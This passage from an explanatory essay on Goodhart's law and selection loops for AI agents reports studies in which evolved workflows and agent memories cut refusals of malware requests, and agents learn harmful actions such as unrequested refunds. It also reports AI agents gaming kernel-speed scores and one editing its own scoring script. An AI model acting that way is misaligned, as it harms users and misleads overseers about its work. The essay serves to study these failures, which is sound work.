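Their clearest case of selection uses AFlow, which searches over workflows. They ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems with the model Qwen2.5-72B and kept the best workflow. They then asked the original and evolved workflows to write malicious software. The original refused 36.3% of the requests and the evolved one 5.6%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

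The evolved workflow writes three solutions and has the model choose or combine them. This is a sensible way to solve coding problems, and nothing in it looks dangerous. But when the request is for malware, the final step tends to prefer the most complete answer. In one example, one solution only printed messages to imitate contact with an attacker's server, another really made contact, and the workflow chose the second. The selection tasks contained no malicious requests, so refusing less often did not lower the workflow's score. Telling the final step to consider safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

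Shao and colleagues tested only one evolved workflow, and they did not compare it with workflows the search had rejected. The size of the drop may therefore be specific to this workflow, and the same step might have done just as much harm if a person had added it.

An agent's memories can also change its behaviour. A coding agent called SE-Agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench and summarised the strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

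In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models invented records of earlier customers, showing the action taken and the feedback it got. A customer-service agent whose records linked refunds to good ratings started offering refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. Across 40 such cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action that had worked before more than 60% of the time. Without the records, no model did so. The researchers wrote the records to be tempting, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

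They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see how the change develops. The agent behaved stably for more than 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and got a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A team that checked only the first 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong.

The results on tools are harder to interpret because neither of the two tests compares an agent before and after it evolves. In the first, eight models made a tool for one task and then reused it in a setting where security mattered. Across 25 test cases, they behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% to 76%. In the second, researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the best of six models refused to turn it into a tool only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that to 69%. The tests show that agents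 acquire unsafe tools, but they don't show whether selection makes agents worse at spotting them.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Whether these mismatches grow as selection gets stronger depends on why the measure and the goal differ. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

The **regressional** problem is that selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate the score, as in the winner's curse. These errors can be systematic as well as random, as when a test always overrates a certain kind of harness, and repeating the test doesn't remove that bias.

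In the **extremal** case, the measure follows the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. One reason is that somebody fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases. For example, shorter repairs tend to be better, so a team might reward brevity, but the shortest repair may be to delete the broken feature. The other reason is that the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

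A **causal** failure happens when somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Suppose careful agents run more tests and also fix more bugs, so the team starts rewarding the number of test runs. The proposer then adds an instruction to run every test ten times, which increases the number of test runs but not the number of bugs fixed. This can happen even if somebody understands the original relationship perfectly. For example, a correct map of wind speeds becomes wrong after enough windmills are built, because they slow the wind.

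In the **adversarial** case, someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. People can also shift their effort to whatever the measure counts.

A selection loop can run into all four. The rule that keeps high scorers is enough to cause the first two. The third needs someone to change the designs, which is the proposer's job. The fourth needs a party with its own aims, and the AI models that reran training in search of lucky scores may have come close to being one.

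### Does stronger selection make it worse?

For the regressional case, mathematics gives a fairly clear answer. Thomas and Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, write the score *U* as

*U* = *V* + *X*

where *V* is true value and *X* is an independent error. What happens under strong selection depends on the tails of the two distributions, which means how quickly very large values become rare.

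Extreme values become rare very quickly on a bell curve. Fewer than 1% of values that are at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above. If a design's true value and the error in its score both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high true value and a fairly large error, because an enormous value of either is so rare. Stronger selection therefore keeps finding better designs, even though their scores exaggerate how good they are.

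When errors have a heavy tail, a huge error is not much rarer than a large one. An extreme score is then most likely to come from a single enormous error, and the design that received the score can be ordinary.

The table compares two invented cases. In both, true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the thin-tailed case, the error follows the same kind of curve. In the heavy-tailed case, 99 designs in 100 get exactly the right score and the other has an error of at least 3. The chance that such an error exceeds *x* is 3/*x*, so half exceed 6 and a tenth exceed 30.

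| Designs kept | Average true value, thin-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.46 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed measure works better under mild selection because it is usually exactly right. Among the top 1% of designs, however, nine out of ten are there because of an error. In the top 0.1%, nearly all of them are, and the designs are hardly better than ones picked at random. A team that tested this measure on a few dozen designs would probably think it was excellent.

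Thomas and Kwa prove the general result. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, then as the required score rises without limit, average value falls back to what it would be with no selection. If the error's tail is instead lighter than an exponential curve, average value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, higher scores go with lower value among the top scorers.

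Thomas and Kwa call the loss of all benefit "catastrophic". Some readers objected that ending up where one started is not catastrophic. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant the word as machine-learning researchers use it, for a system that completely forgets an earlier skill. In their model, the selected designs cannot be worse than average in the limit, because the model assumes that error is independent of value. That assumption is false when a measure rewards something harmful.

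The assumption is a strong one in any case. A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post describes a measure with bell-curve errors for designs within one standard deviation of average and no error for the rest. Extreme selection on this measure ends up with designs no more than one standard deviation above average, because only mediocre designs can get a huge score through error. If every design had the same bell-curve error, the benefit would keep growing as selection became more extreme, even though the best designs would be scored less accurately.

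Kernel speedups look heavy-tailed, since Sakana AI's searches produced mostly small real gains and a few enormous fake ones. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the theorem about unlimited scores does not strictly apply to it. The wrong design can still win, because one fault that gives it full marks is enough to beat every design that works as intended. Capping the score therefore gives little protection unless scoring errors are also small compared with the real differences between designs.

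The same problem affects language models that learn from human ratings. Developers often penalise such a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error in the ratings is heavy-tailed, this penalty still allows behaviour that gets an extremely high rating but is no more useful than the original.

### Choosing at random from the top

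One remedy is to select less hard. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, choosing at random from the top fraction *q* of candidates instead of taking the one with the highest score. Each row of the table above gives the average result of a random choice from that fraction. With the heavy-tailed error, a random pick from the top 10% has an average value of 1.62, while one from the top 0.1% has an average value near zero.

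Quantilisation also comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about tails or independence. If a share *p* of the proposer's candidates have a certain fault, then the chance of choosing a faulty one is at most

*p* / *q*

Suppose each harness the team generates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly leaking customers' data, and the team generates 1,000 harnesses. The chance that at least one leaks is 63%. In the worst case, leaking also raises a harness's score above all the others, so a team that picks the top scorer will pick a leaky harness 63% of the time. If the team instead picks at random from the top 100, the chance is at most 1%, because even if every leaky harness reaches the top 100, there is only one on average.

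By the same argument, the expected harm of any kind from a quantilised choice is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from a random candidate, even if the team doesn't know what the harm is or how to test for it.

Choosing at random from the top designs sacrifices some performance. If the scores are accurate and quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 designs is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than the average design. A random choice from the top 10% is on average only 1.75 better, so the team gives up nearly half the gain from testing 1,000 designs. The team also has to pick *q* without knowing how heavy the tail is, and a larger *q* is safer but gains less.

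A loop that tries only a few candidates per round has some of this protection. The best of ten random candidates is at most ten times as likely to be faulty as a single random candidate, which is the same limit as for choosing at random from the top 10%. Its average quality is a little lower than that of the top 10%, at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but finding it takes only ten candidates.

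The guarantee depends on how rarely the proposer produces faulty candidates. If a fifth of them are faulty, choosing from the top 10% guarantees nothing, because *p*/*q* is greater than 1. A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post makes a similar point about a related theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw. The theorem limits the gap between measured and true reward if the two are correlated in ordinary behaviour and the selected behaviour stays close enough to it. The commenter expects the theorem to be useful mainly when the ordinary behaviour is already capable.

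Repeated selection weakens quantilisation's protection further, because it limits only the risk of new faults in each round, and old faults stay in the lineage. A risk of up to 1% per round can grow to 39% over 50 rounds. Quantilisation also does little about a flaw that most high scorers share. If nearly every workflow that does well on coding problems also refuses fewer malicious requests, a workflow chosen at random from them probably will too.

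## What happens when human organisations are selected by measures they can game?

People who run a school or hospital usually know in advance how the government will score it. A teacher who learns in September that next spring's test results will decide her bonus can change her lessons the same week, whereas a harness cannot adapt to the 50 bugs until the proposer rewrites it. Selection also happens, because governments sack managers with poor figures and organisations copy rivals with good ones. According to Campbell's law, this kind of pressure corrupts a measure, but the law does not specify how much, or what an employer or government should do about it.

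### Why a weaker reward can be better

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a bonus affects both how hard teachers work and how they divide their time between teaching what is tested and teaching what is not.

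In an invented example, a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends 10 hours a week teaching basic skills and 10 teaching reasoning. An hour of either is worth £30 to the pupils. The school can measure only basic skills, so it offers a bonus for each extra hour's worth of progress there. Because the extra work tires her, the teacher drops one hour of reasoning for every two she adds to basic skills. She keeps adding hours until the bonus for the next one would only just compensate her for the effort and lost free time. If the compensation she needs for each extra hour rises steadily from zero, it averages half the bonus.

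| Bonus per extra hour | Basic skills (hours) | Reasoning (hours) | Benefit to pupils | Cost to teacher | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £15 | 12 | 9 | £30 | £15 | £15 |
| £30 | 14 | 8 | £60 | £60 | £0 |
| £45 | 16 | 7 | £90 | £135 | −£45 |

The bonus itself cancels out, since the teacher receives what the school pays. The best bonus is £15. A bonus of £30, the obvious choice because that is what an hour is worth, achieves nothing overall. A government that compared these schemes by their basic-skills results would pick the £45 bonus, which is the worst of the four.

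If the measurement is accurate, the best bonus is

*b*₁ − *s* × *b*₂

where *b*₁ is the value of an hour on the measured task, *b*₂ is the value of an hour on the other task, and *s* is the time lost from the other task for each extra hour on the measured one. Here that gives 30 − ½ × 30 = 15. If an hour of reasoning were worth £60, the best bonus would be zero. A noisy measure lowers the best bonus further when the teacher dislikes risk. If the two tasks help each other, *s* is negative and the bonus should be larger than £30.

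Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, for a builder who can shift attention freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and working carefully, which the customer cannot. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder will willingly do some work for a fixed fee, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the builder's attention away from care, so the customer does best to pay a fixed fee. This may explain why home improvement contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although contracts for commercial buildings, where quality is easier to specify and check, often do.

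Another remedy is for an employer to put the easily measured tasks into one job with a strong reward and the others into a second job without one. This only works if the tasks can be separated. In teaching, for example, that is hard, because a teacher can't easily teach sums without affecting how pupils reason.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

A lender, unlike the school, may want only an accurate forecast. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) study decisions where people alter the data to get a better result, as when borrowers open or close accounts to raise their credit scores. The more heavily a decision depends on such data, the less informative the data become. Frankel and Kartik show that the decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than would otherwise seem best.

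The following invented case shows why. A bank wants to predict how reliable borrowers are. Their credit scores would be perfectly accurate if nobody gamed them, but borrowers put more work into gaming as the bank gives the score more weight, and some are better at it than others. Suppose that reliability and skill at gaming are unrelated, and that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the bank gives the score a weight *w*, then

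score = reliability + *w* × skill at gaming

forecast = *w* × score

average squared error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

A naive bank chooses a weight of 1, using data from before anyone gamed the score. Its error is then 1, no better than if it had ignored the score. A bank that re-estimates the weight each year from the latest data settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, which brings the error down to 0.29.

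The bank will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Borrowers game the score less at that weight, so the bank's statisticians will see that 0.74 would have predicted this year's borrowers better. If the bank then raises the weight, gaming increases and the advantage disappears. But in this example, the bank gets most of the benefit from noticing that borrowers respond, and committing to the lower weight adds only a little.

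### How science can get worse without cheating

Both of those models need people who respond to a reward. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show that research methods can get worse even if no scientist responds to incentives at all. In their simulation, 100 laboratories always report honestly but differ in effort, which means how rigorous their methods are, on a scale from 1 to 100. The simulation repeats these steps up to a million times:

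1. Each laboratory may start a study. With effort *e*, its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(*e*), because careful work takes longer.
2. It tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. If the hypothesis is true, the laboratory confirms it with probability *W*, which starts at 0.8. If it is false, the laboratory wrongly confirms it with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*).
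3. It publishes a positive result and gets credit for the paper. Negative results on new hypotheses never appear.
4. One laboratory closes, the oldest of ten drawn at random.
5. A new laboratory replaces it and copies the methods of the one with the most credit among another random ten. Occasionally a small random change creeps in.

The formulas show what selection has to work with when *W* stays at 0.8:

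| Effort | Studies per 100 turns | False hypotheses wrongly confirmed | Papers per 100 turns | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the least careful laboratory publishes more than eight times as much as the most careful one, so new laboratories tend to copy careless methods. When effort could change, it fell and false findings increased. When the researchers held effort constant and let *W*, the probability of confirming a true hypothesis, change, the laboratories' methods came to confirm every hypothesis, true or false.

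They then added replication, under assumptions that favoured it. Journals published every attempt to repeat an earlier finding, each worth half as much credit as a new result, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that finding had earned. Replications rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When the researchers fixed the share at 50%, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

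A simpler simulation without copying helps explain why such a severe penalty failed. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more credit on average than careless ones, but the highest totals belonged to careless laboratories that were lucky enough to avoid a failed replication. In the simulation with copying, each new laboratory copied the best of ten, so these lucky careless laboratories had the most descendants.

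Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and for small effects it averaged only 24%. It had not risen, although methodologists had been asking for larger studies since 1962. This fits the model but doesn't show that selection was the cause. Scientists may also run small studies because they know these are quicker.

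The simulation is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Cutting effort does not make a laboratory worse at detecting true effects, so by the formulas the careless laboratory also publishes more true findings than the careful one (8 per 100 turns against 5). The statistician Andrew Gelman was sympathetic to the argument from the start. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), he already saw incentives for scientists to chase significant results, for journalists to publish them, and for scientists and journals to refuse to consider that published results might be spurious. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin challenge the conclusion with a 2021 model in which laboratories can also spend effort on theory, to find hypotheses that are more likely to be true. This can restore careful work even without replication.

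### Which organisations are worth copying?

The lucky careless laboratories illustrate a more general problem with copying the winner. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that an extreme result can indicate that an organisation's results depend heavily on luck.

Suppose that skill among firms follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A firm's result is its skill plus luck. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 in nine firms out of ten, but of 3 in the tenth, which might be in a riskier market. Skill and risk are unrelated. The average skill behind each result is then:

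| Result | Share of such firms that are the risky kind | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | Over 99% | 0.51 |

A firm with a result of 4 is on average less skilled than one with a result of 1. Someone choosing a firm to copy would do better to pick one that did well but not spectacularly, or to find out first which firms are the risky kind. The cause is the same as with the heavy-tailed scoring errors in kernel speedups, except that here the measurement is accurate and luck affects the result itself.

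Repeated selection may not correct this. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the survivors' average skill may rise at first and later fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

Selection can also go wrong because of when performance is measured. In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) study organisations that are still learning while the market weeds out the weak. They point out that a performance gap between organisations at one moment need not last. An organisation's performance can change as it searches for improvements, even if its way of searching stays the same. Suppose one firm makes small changes that raise its profit from 10 to 14 in two years and then runs out of ideas. A second firm rebuilds its whole business, and its profit drops to 6 for two years but would reach 25 in the fifth. Investors who close the less profitable firm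 after two years lose the one that would have earned more by the fifth. Waiting longer before selecting would help in this example, but investors would also fund firms that never recover for longer.

### Targets in the English health service

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for England's public health organisations, known as trusts. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score, and managers with bad figures risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, so Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, could use them for comparison.

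The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some ambulance trusts managed only 40%, but once the target counted towards their ratings, even the worst managed nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost none of the patients waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

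There was also plenty of gaming. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. A graph of the times should slope down smoothly, but in some trusts it had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate target limited how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, and staff moved some trolleys into hallways and classed them as beds.

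The worst reported harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Nobody knows how common such gaming was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts found errors in at least one waiting-time measure at 19, and deliberate misreporting at three. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations seem to have gamed the targets. Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported gains were dramatic but that it is impossible to tell how much was genuine.

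### Altered answers in Chicago

School tests allow a better check, because pupils can take them again. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago pupils' test answers from 1993 to 2000 for signs of cheating by teachers and school administrators. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and stalled or fell the next, and for odd patterns in the answers, such as several pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They estimate that serious cheating happened in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. After 1996, when the city made test results more important, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others.

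The head of the city's schools then invited Jacob and Levitt to test the method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that 117 classrooms took a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original. Specially trained staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets. The sample included classrooms with suspicious answers, some with large gains but normal answers, and some picked at random. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

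| Classrooms | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |

The random classrooms lost only 2.3 points in reading and maths combined, so pupils cannot have been trying much less hard the second time. The classrooms with large gains and normal answers are an even more useful comparison, because they should have dropped too if the big drops had come from good luck running out.

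A city that rewarded the highest reading gains would have first rewarded the classrooms suspected of cheating, whose average gain was 28.8 points, against 20.6 for honest classrooms with high gains. On the retest, the suspected classrooms' gain over the year shrank to 12.6 points, slightly below normal. Other classrooms had suspicious answers but only ordinary gains. Without the cheating, their pupils had gained only about half a year's worth of reading, so the tampering had hidden some of the classrooms that most needed help.

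The best sign that a classroom's scores would drop on the retest was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers look more damning but were a fairly weak sign. Budget limits kept many equally suspicious classrooms out of the retest. The city opened investigations into 29 of the classrooms it retested.

### When the improvement is real

The same retest is good evidence for measuring schools. The 17 classrooms with large gains and normal answer patterns kept all of their reading gain and nearly 90% of their maths gain. Jacob and Levitt think that explicit cheating is too rare to discredit high-stakes testing by itself, and that better checks would make it rarer.

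The retest could not detect teaching to the test, however, because it was another version of the same exam. A class can keep its gain on such a retest even if its teacher neglected everything the exam leaves out. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier studies in which much of the improvement on an exam did not appear on other tests of the same skills.

Patient surveys provide independent evidence for the English health service too. The share of emergency patients who reported waiting less than four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, so the hospitals' own figures were much too high, but patients did notice a real improvement. Bevan and Hood add that, according to government auditors, shorter stays in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had no doubt that the targets worked, because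 they focused managers' attention on waiting times.

The comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom also suggests that at least some of the improvement in England's waiting times was real. Reported waits in the other three countries did not generally get shorter, and only an enormous amount of misreporting could explain the whole difference. Long waits had been a problem for decades, so a crude measure that made managers work on them could do a lot of good. But shorter waits don't show that the service as a whole got better. A study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

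### What anticipation adds

Selection alone needs variation and time. In the bad-science model, careless methods spread only as old laboratories close and new ones copy the survivors. But people who understand a measure can respond to it before anyone has been sacked or copied. For example, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring emergency waits.

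Managers can also game a target by holding back output. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, even if the factory could have produced more. Selecting directors for high output would work against those who held back. Holding back makes sense only if the director expects another target next year.

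It is also hard to test a measure on old data, because people may behave differently when they anticipate being measured. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Investigators later found that a statistical check on deaths in doctors' practices would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the check's threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

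People can also coordinate to game a measure. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* concludes that large cheating scandals in schools tend to start with cheating organised by school and district leaders, so a search for rogue teachers misses the main cause. Jacob and Levitt found signs of cheating by administrators in at least two of the Chicago schools, though most cases looked like the work of individual teachers.

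But people can anticipate getting caught as well as being rewarded. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure for an assessment but leaving its details uncertain until afterwards, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. In Chicago, cheating was less common in mixed-grade classrooms, where pupils in the same room sat two different exams and altering the answers was harder. The threat of being caught can change behaviour even if no one carries it out, whereas blind selection improves nothing until a check removes the offenders.

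## How well do held-out tests protect selection?

Held-out tasks check AI agents much as the retest checked Chicago's classrooms, and they have the same weakness. They expose a design that works only on the tasks used to select it, but not one that exploits something all the tasks share, including the held-out ones.

### Three sets of tasks

Suppose the bug-fixing team collects 150 bugs and, like Ursekar and colleagues, divides them into three sets. The proposer can study the first 50 bugs. It never sees the second 50, which researchers usually call a validation set. The team uses scores on that set to decide which harness to keep, then tests the final harness once on the third 50.

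An instruction that helps only with particular bugs in the first set should not raise the score on the second, so the loop should not select for it. But once the team uses the second set to select harnesses, that set is no longer held out. Suppose the search produces 20 harnesses that would each fix 27 of 50 bugs on average. If their scores vary independently, then because of the winner's curse, the one that scores highest on the second set will fix 33 or 34 bugs there, but only about 27 in the third.

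The second set can also influence the proposer through its scores. If the proposer is given the result that an instruction raised the second score from 28 to 31, it will write more instructions like that one. Later harnesses may then suit those 50 bugs, although the proposer never had access to them.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes experiments that each used 8 tasks to generate changes, 8 or 48 others to validate them, and 56 more for an independent audit. Many teams have far fewer tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that fixes its held-out set at the start and releases only the overall pass rate. On its largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper argues that this is evidence of generalisation, but 10.5 points on 19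 cases is only two cases. Its other held-out sets had four to eight cases, which the paper says reveal little except gross failure.

### AIDE²: public scores and private scores

AIDE², which the company Weco AI describes in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, uses a similar separation to improve a research agent. The agent gets a program and a measure of how well it works, then edits the program, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. It submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over many tasks.

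A second agent runs the outer loop. It reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the incumbent's code. The rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher. The tasks cover machine learning, programming-contest problems and harness design.

The research agent cannot fit its solutions directly to the private data, because it never sees the private scores. A rewrite also cannot win by spending more money. But the outer agent does see the private scores, and the loop still selects the agent with the highest one.

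In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites. The 0.778 is the best of up to 100 noisy grades, so it is probably a little too high.

The researchers therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks not used for selection. Three covered familiar kinds of work (contest problems, machine-learning competitions and research code). The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on all four. An earlier incumbent, from step 47, beat the final agent on two of them, including the weather task. Both evolved agents found nearly the same improvement to the weather model in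 all three runs, while the starting agent and the staff's agent each found a comparable one at most once.

This is good evidence of transfer, and the changes to the agent make transfer plausible. The starting agent always builds on its best solution so far and rereads its entire history at every step. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which makes its typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, so it can try more ideas for the same money.

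Some of the other changes had less to do with research. The final agent has a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent chose. The agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test if a single test failed. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. It also shows that the agent could affect how the system calculated its private score.

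### Less gaming, for unknown reasons

The researchers also checked whether selection had made the agents more inclined to game their scores. They asked the agents to speed up kernels for graphics chips, a kind of task that was not in the selection set, and then put each kernel into a real training program to see whether the speedup survived. The starting agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases, the step-47 agent in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The staff's agent gamed it in 39%.

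The loop had not selected for less gaming, and nobody knows which rewrites caused the decline. One rewrite that may have contributed added an instruction to every request for code, reminding the model that it will be scored on private data. The researchers did not test this by removing the instruction. The decline was from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent beat the staff's agent by only three cases. These results don't establish that private scores reduce gaming in general, because the researchers did not compare this loop with one that selected on public scores.

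In a further experiment, the "ignition test", the researchers examined whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents. They put this agent, from step 47, in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the staff's agent in charge of three others. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the staff's agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the staff's agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

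### How scores give away a hidden test

A set of test questions can leak even if nobody sees the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on contests such as those on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on a public part of the test data and uses a private part for the final ranking. For questions with yes-or-no answers, the attack works like this:

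1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of those sets gave.

Each set that scores above 50% matches the correct public answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 public questions and 500 random submissions, the final entry would score about 58% on the public part but still 50% on the private part, because it contains no knowledge about the subject.

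An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who picks variables that look useful in both a training set and a held-out set, then tests the resulting classifier on the same held-out set. With 10,000 meaningless variables and random labels, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data.

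### The Ladder and Thresholdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it is clearly better than the best one so far. If *R* is the best score already announced and *η* is a fixed margin, a new design *h* must satisfy

*S*(*h*) > *R* + *η*

If it does, the Ladder announces its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise it announces *R* again.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the best announced score is 55%. A new harness fixes 62% of the hidden bugs. That is above 60%, so the Ladder accepts it and announces 60%. The next harness fixes 64%, but it needed more than 65%, so the Ladder rejects it and announces 60% again. The proposer learns only that the second harness fell short, and can't tell whether that harness fixed 64% of the bugs or 10%.

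With a margin of 5 points, the announced score can rise only about 20 times, however many designs the loop tries. Every rejected design gets the same response, so the proposer learns little about the hidden tasks. But the margin also made the loop reject a harness that may really have been better.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But by their formula, a loop that tests 100 designs with a 5-point margin needs about 40,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of keeping the error under 10 points, and agent benchmarks usually have a few hundred at most. The formula covers the worst case, so the Ladder may do much better in practice. In a simulation of the attack with 4,000 questions, the score drifted only slightly under a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically.

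Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, uses the hidden set to check scores from tasks that the proposer can see. It compares a design's two scores, adding a little random noise to the comparison. If the scores are close, it returns the visible score unchanged. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with some noise added. After a fixed number of these corrections, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the budget is 10 corrections. One harness fixes 60% of the visible bugs and 58% of the hidden ones. The 2-point gap is below the threshold, so Thresholdout returns the visible score, 60%. Another harness fixes 70% of the visible bugs but only 59% of the hidden ones. Because this gap exceeds the threshold, Thresholdout returns the hidden score with a little noise added, such as 59.4%, and nine corrections remain.

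Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with meaningless variables. Its answers could be off by up to 4 points, because it treats any gap smaller than the threshold as agreement. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, so the full guarantee does not apply, though the experiment shows that the method can work.

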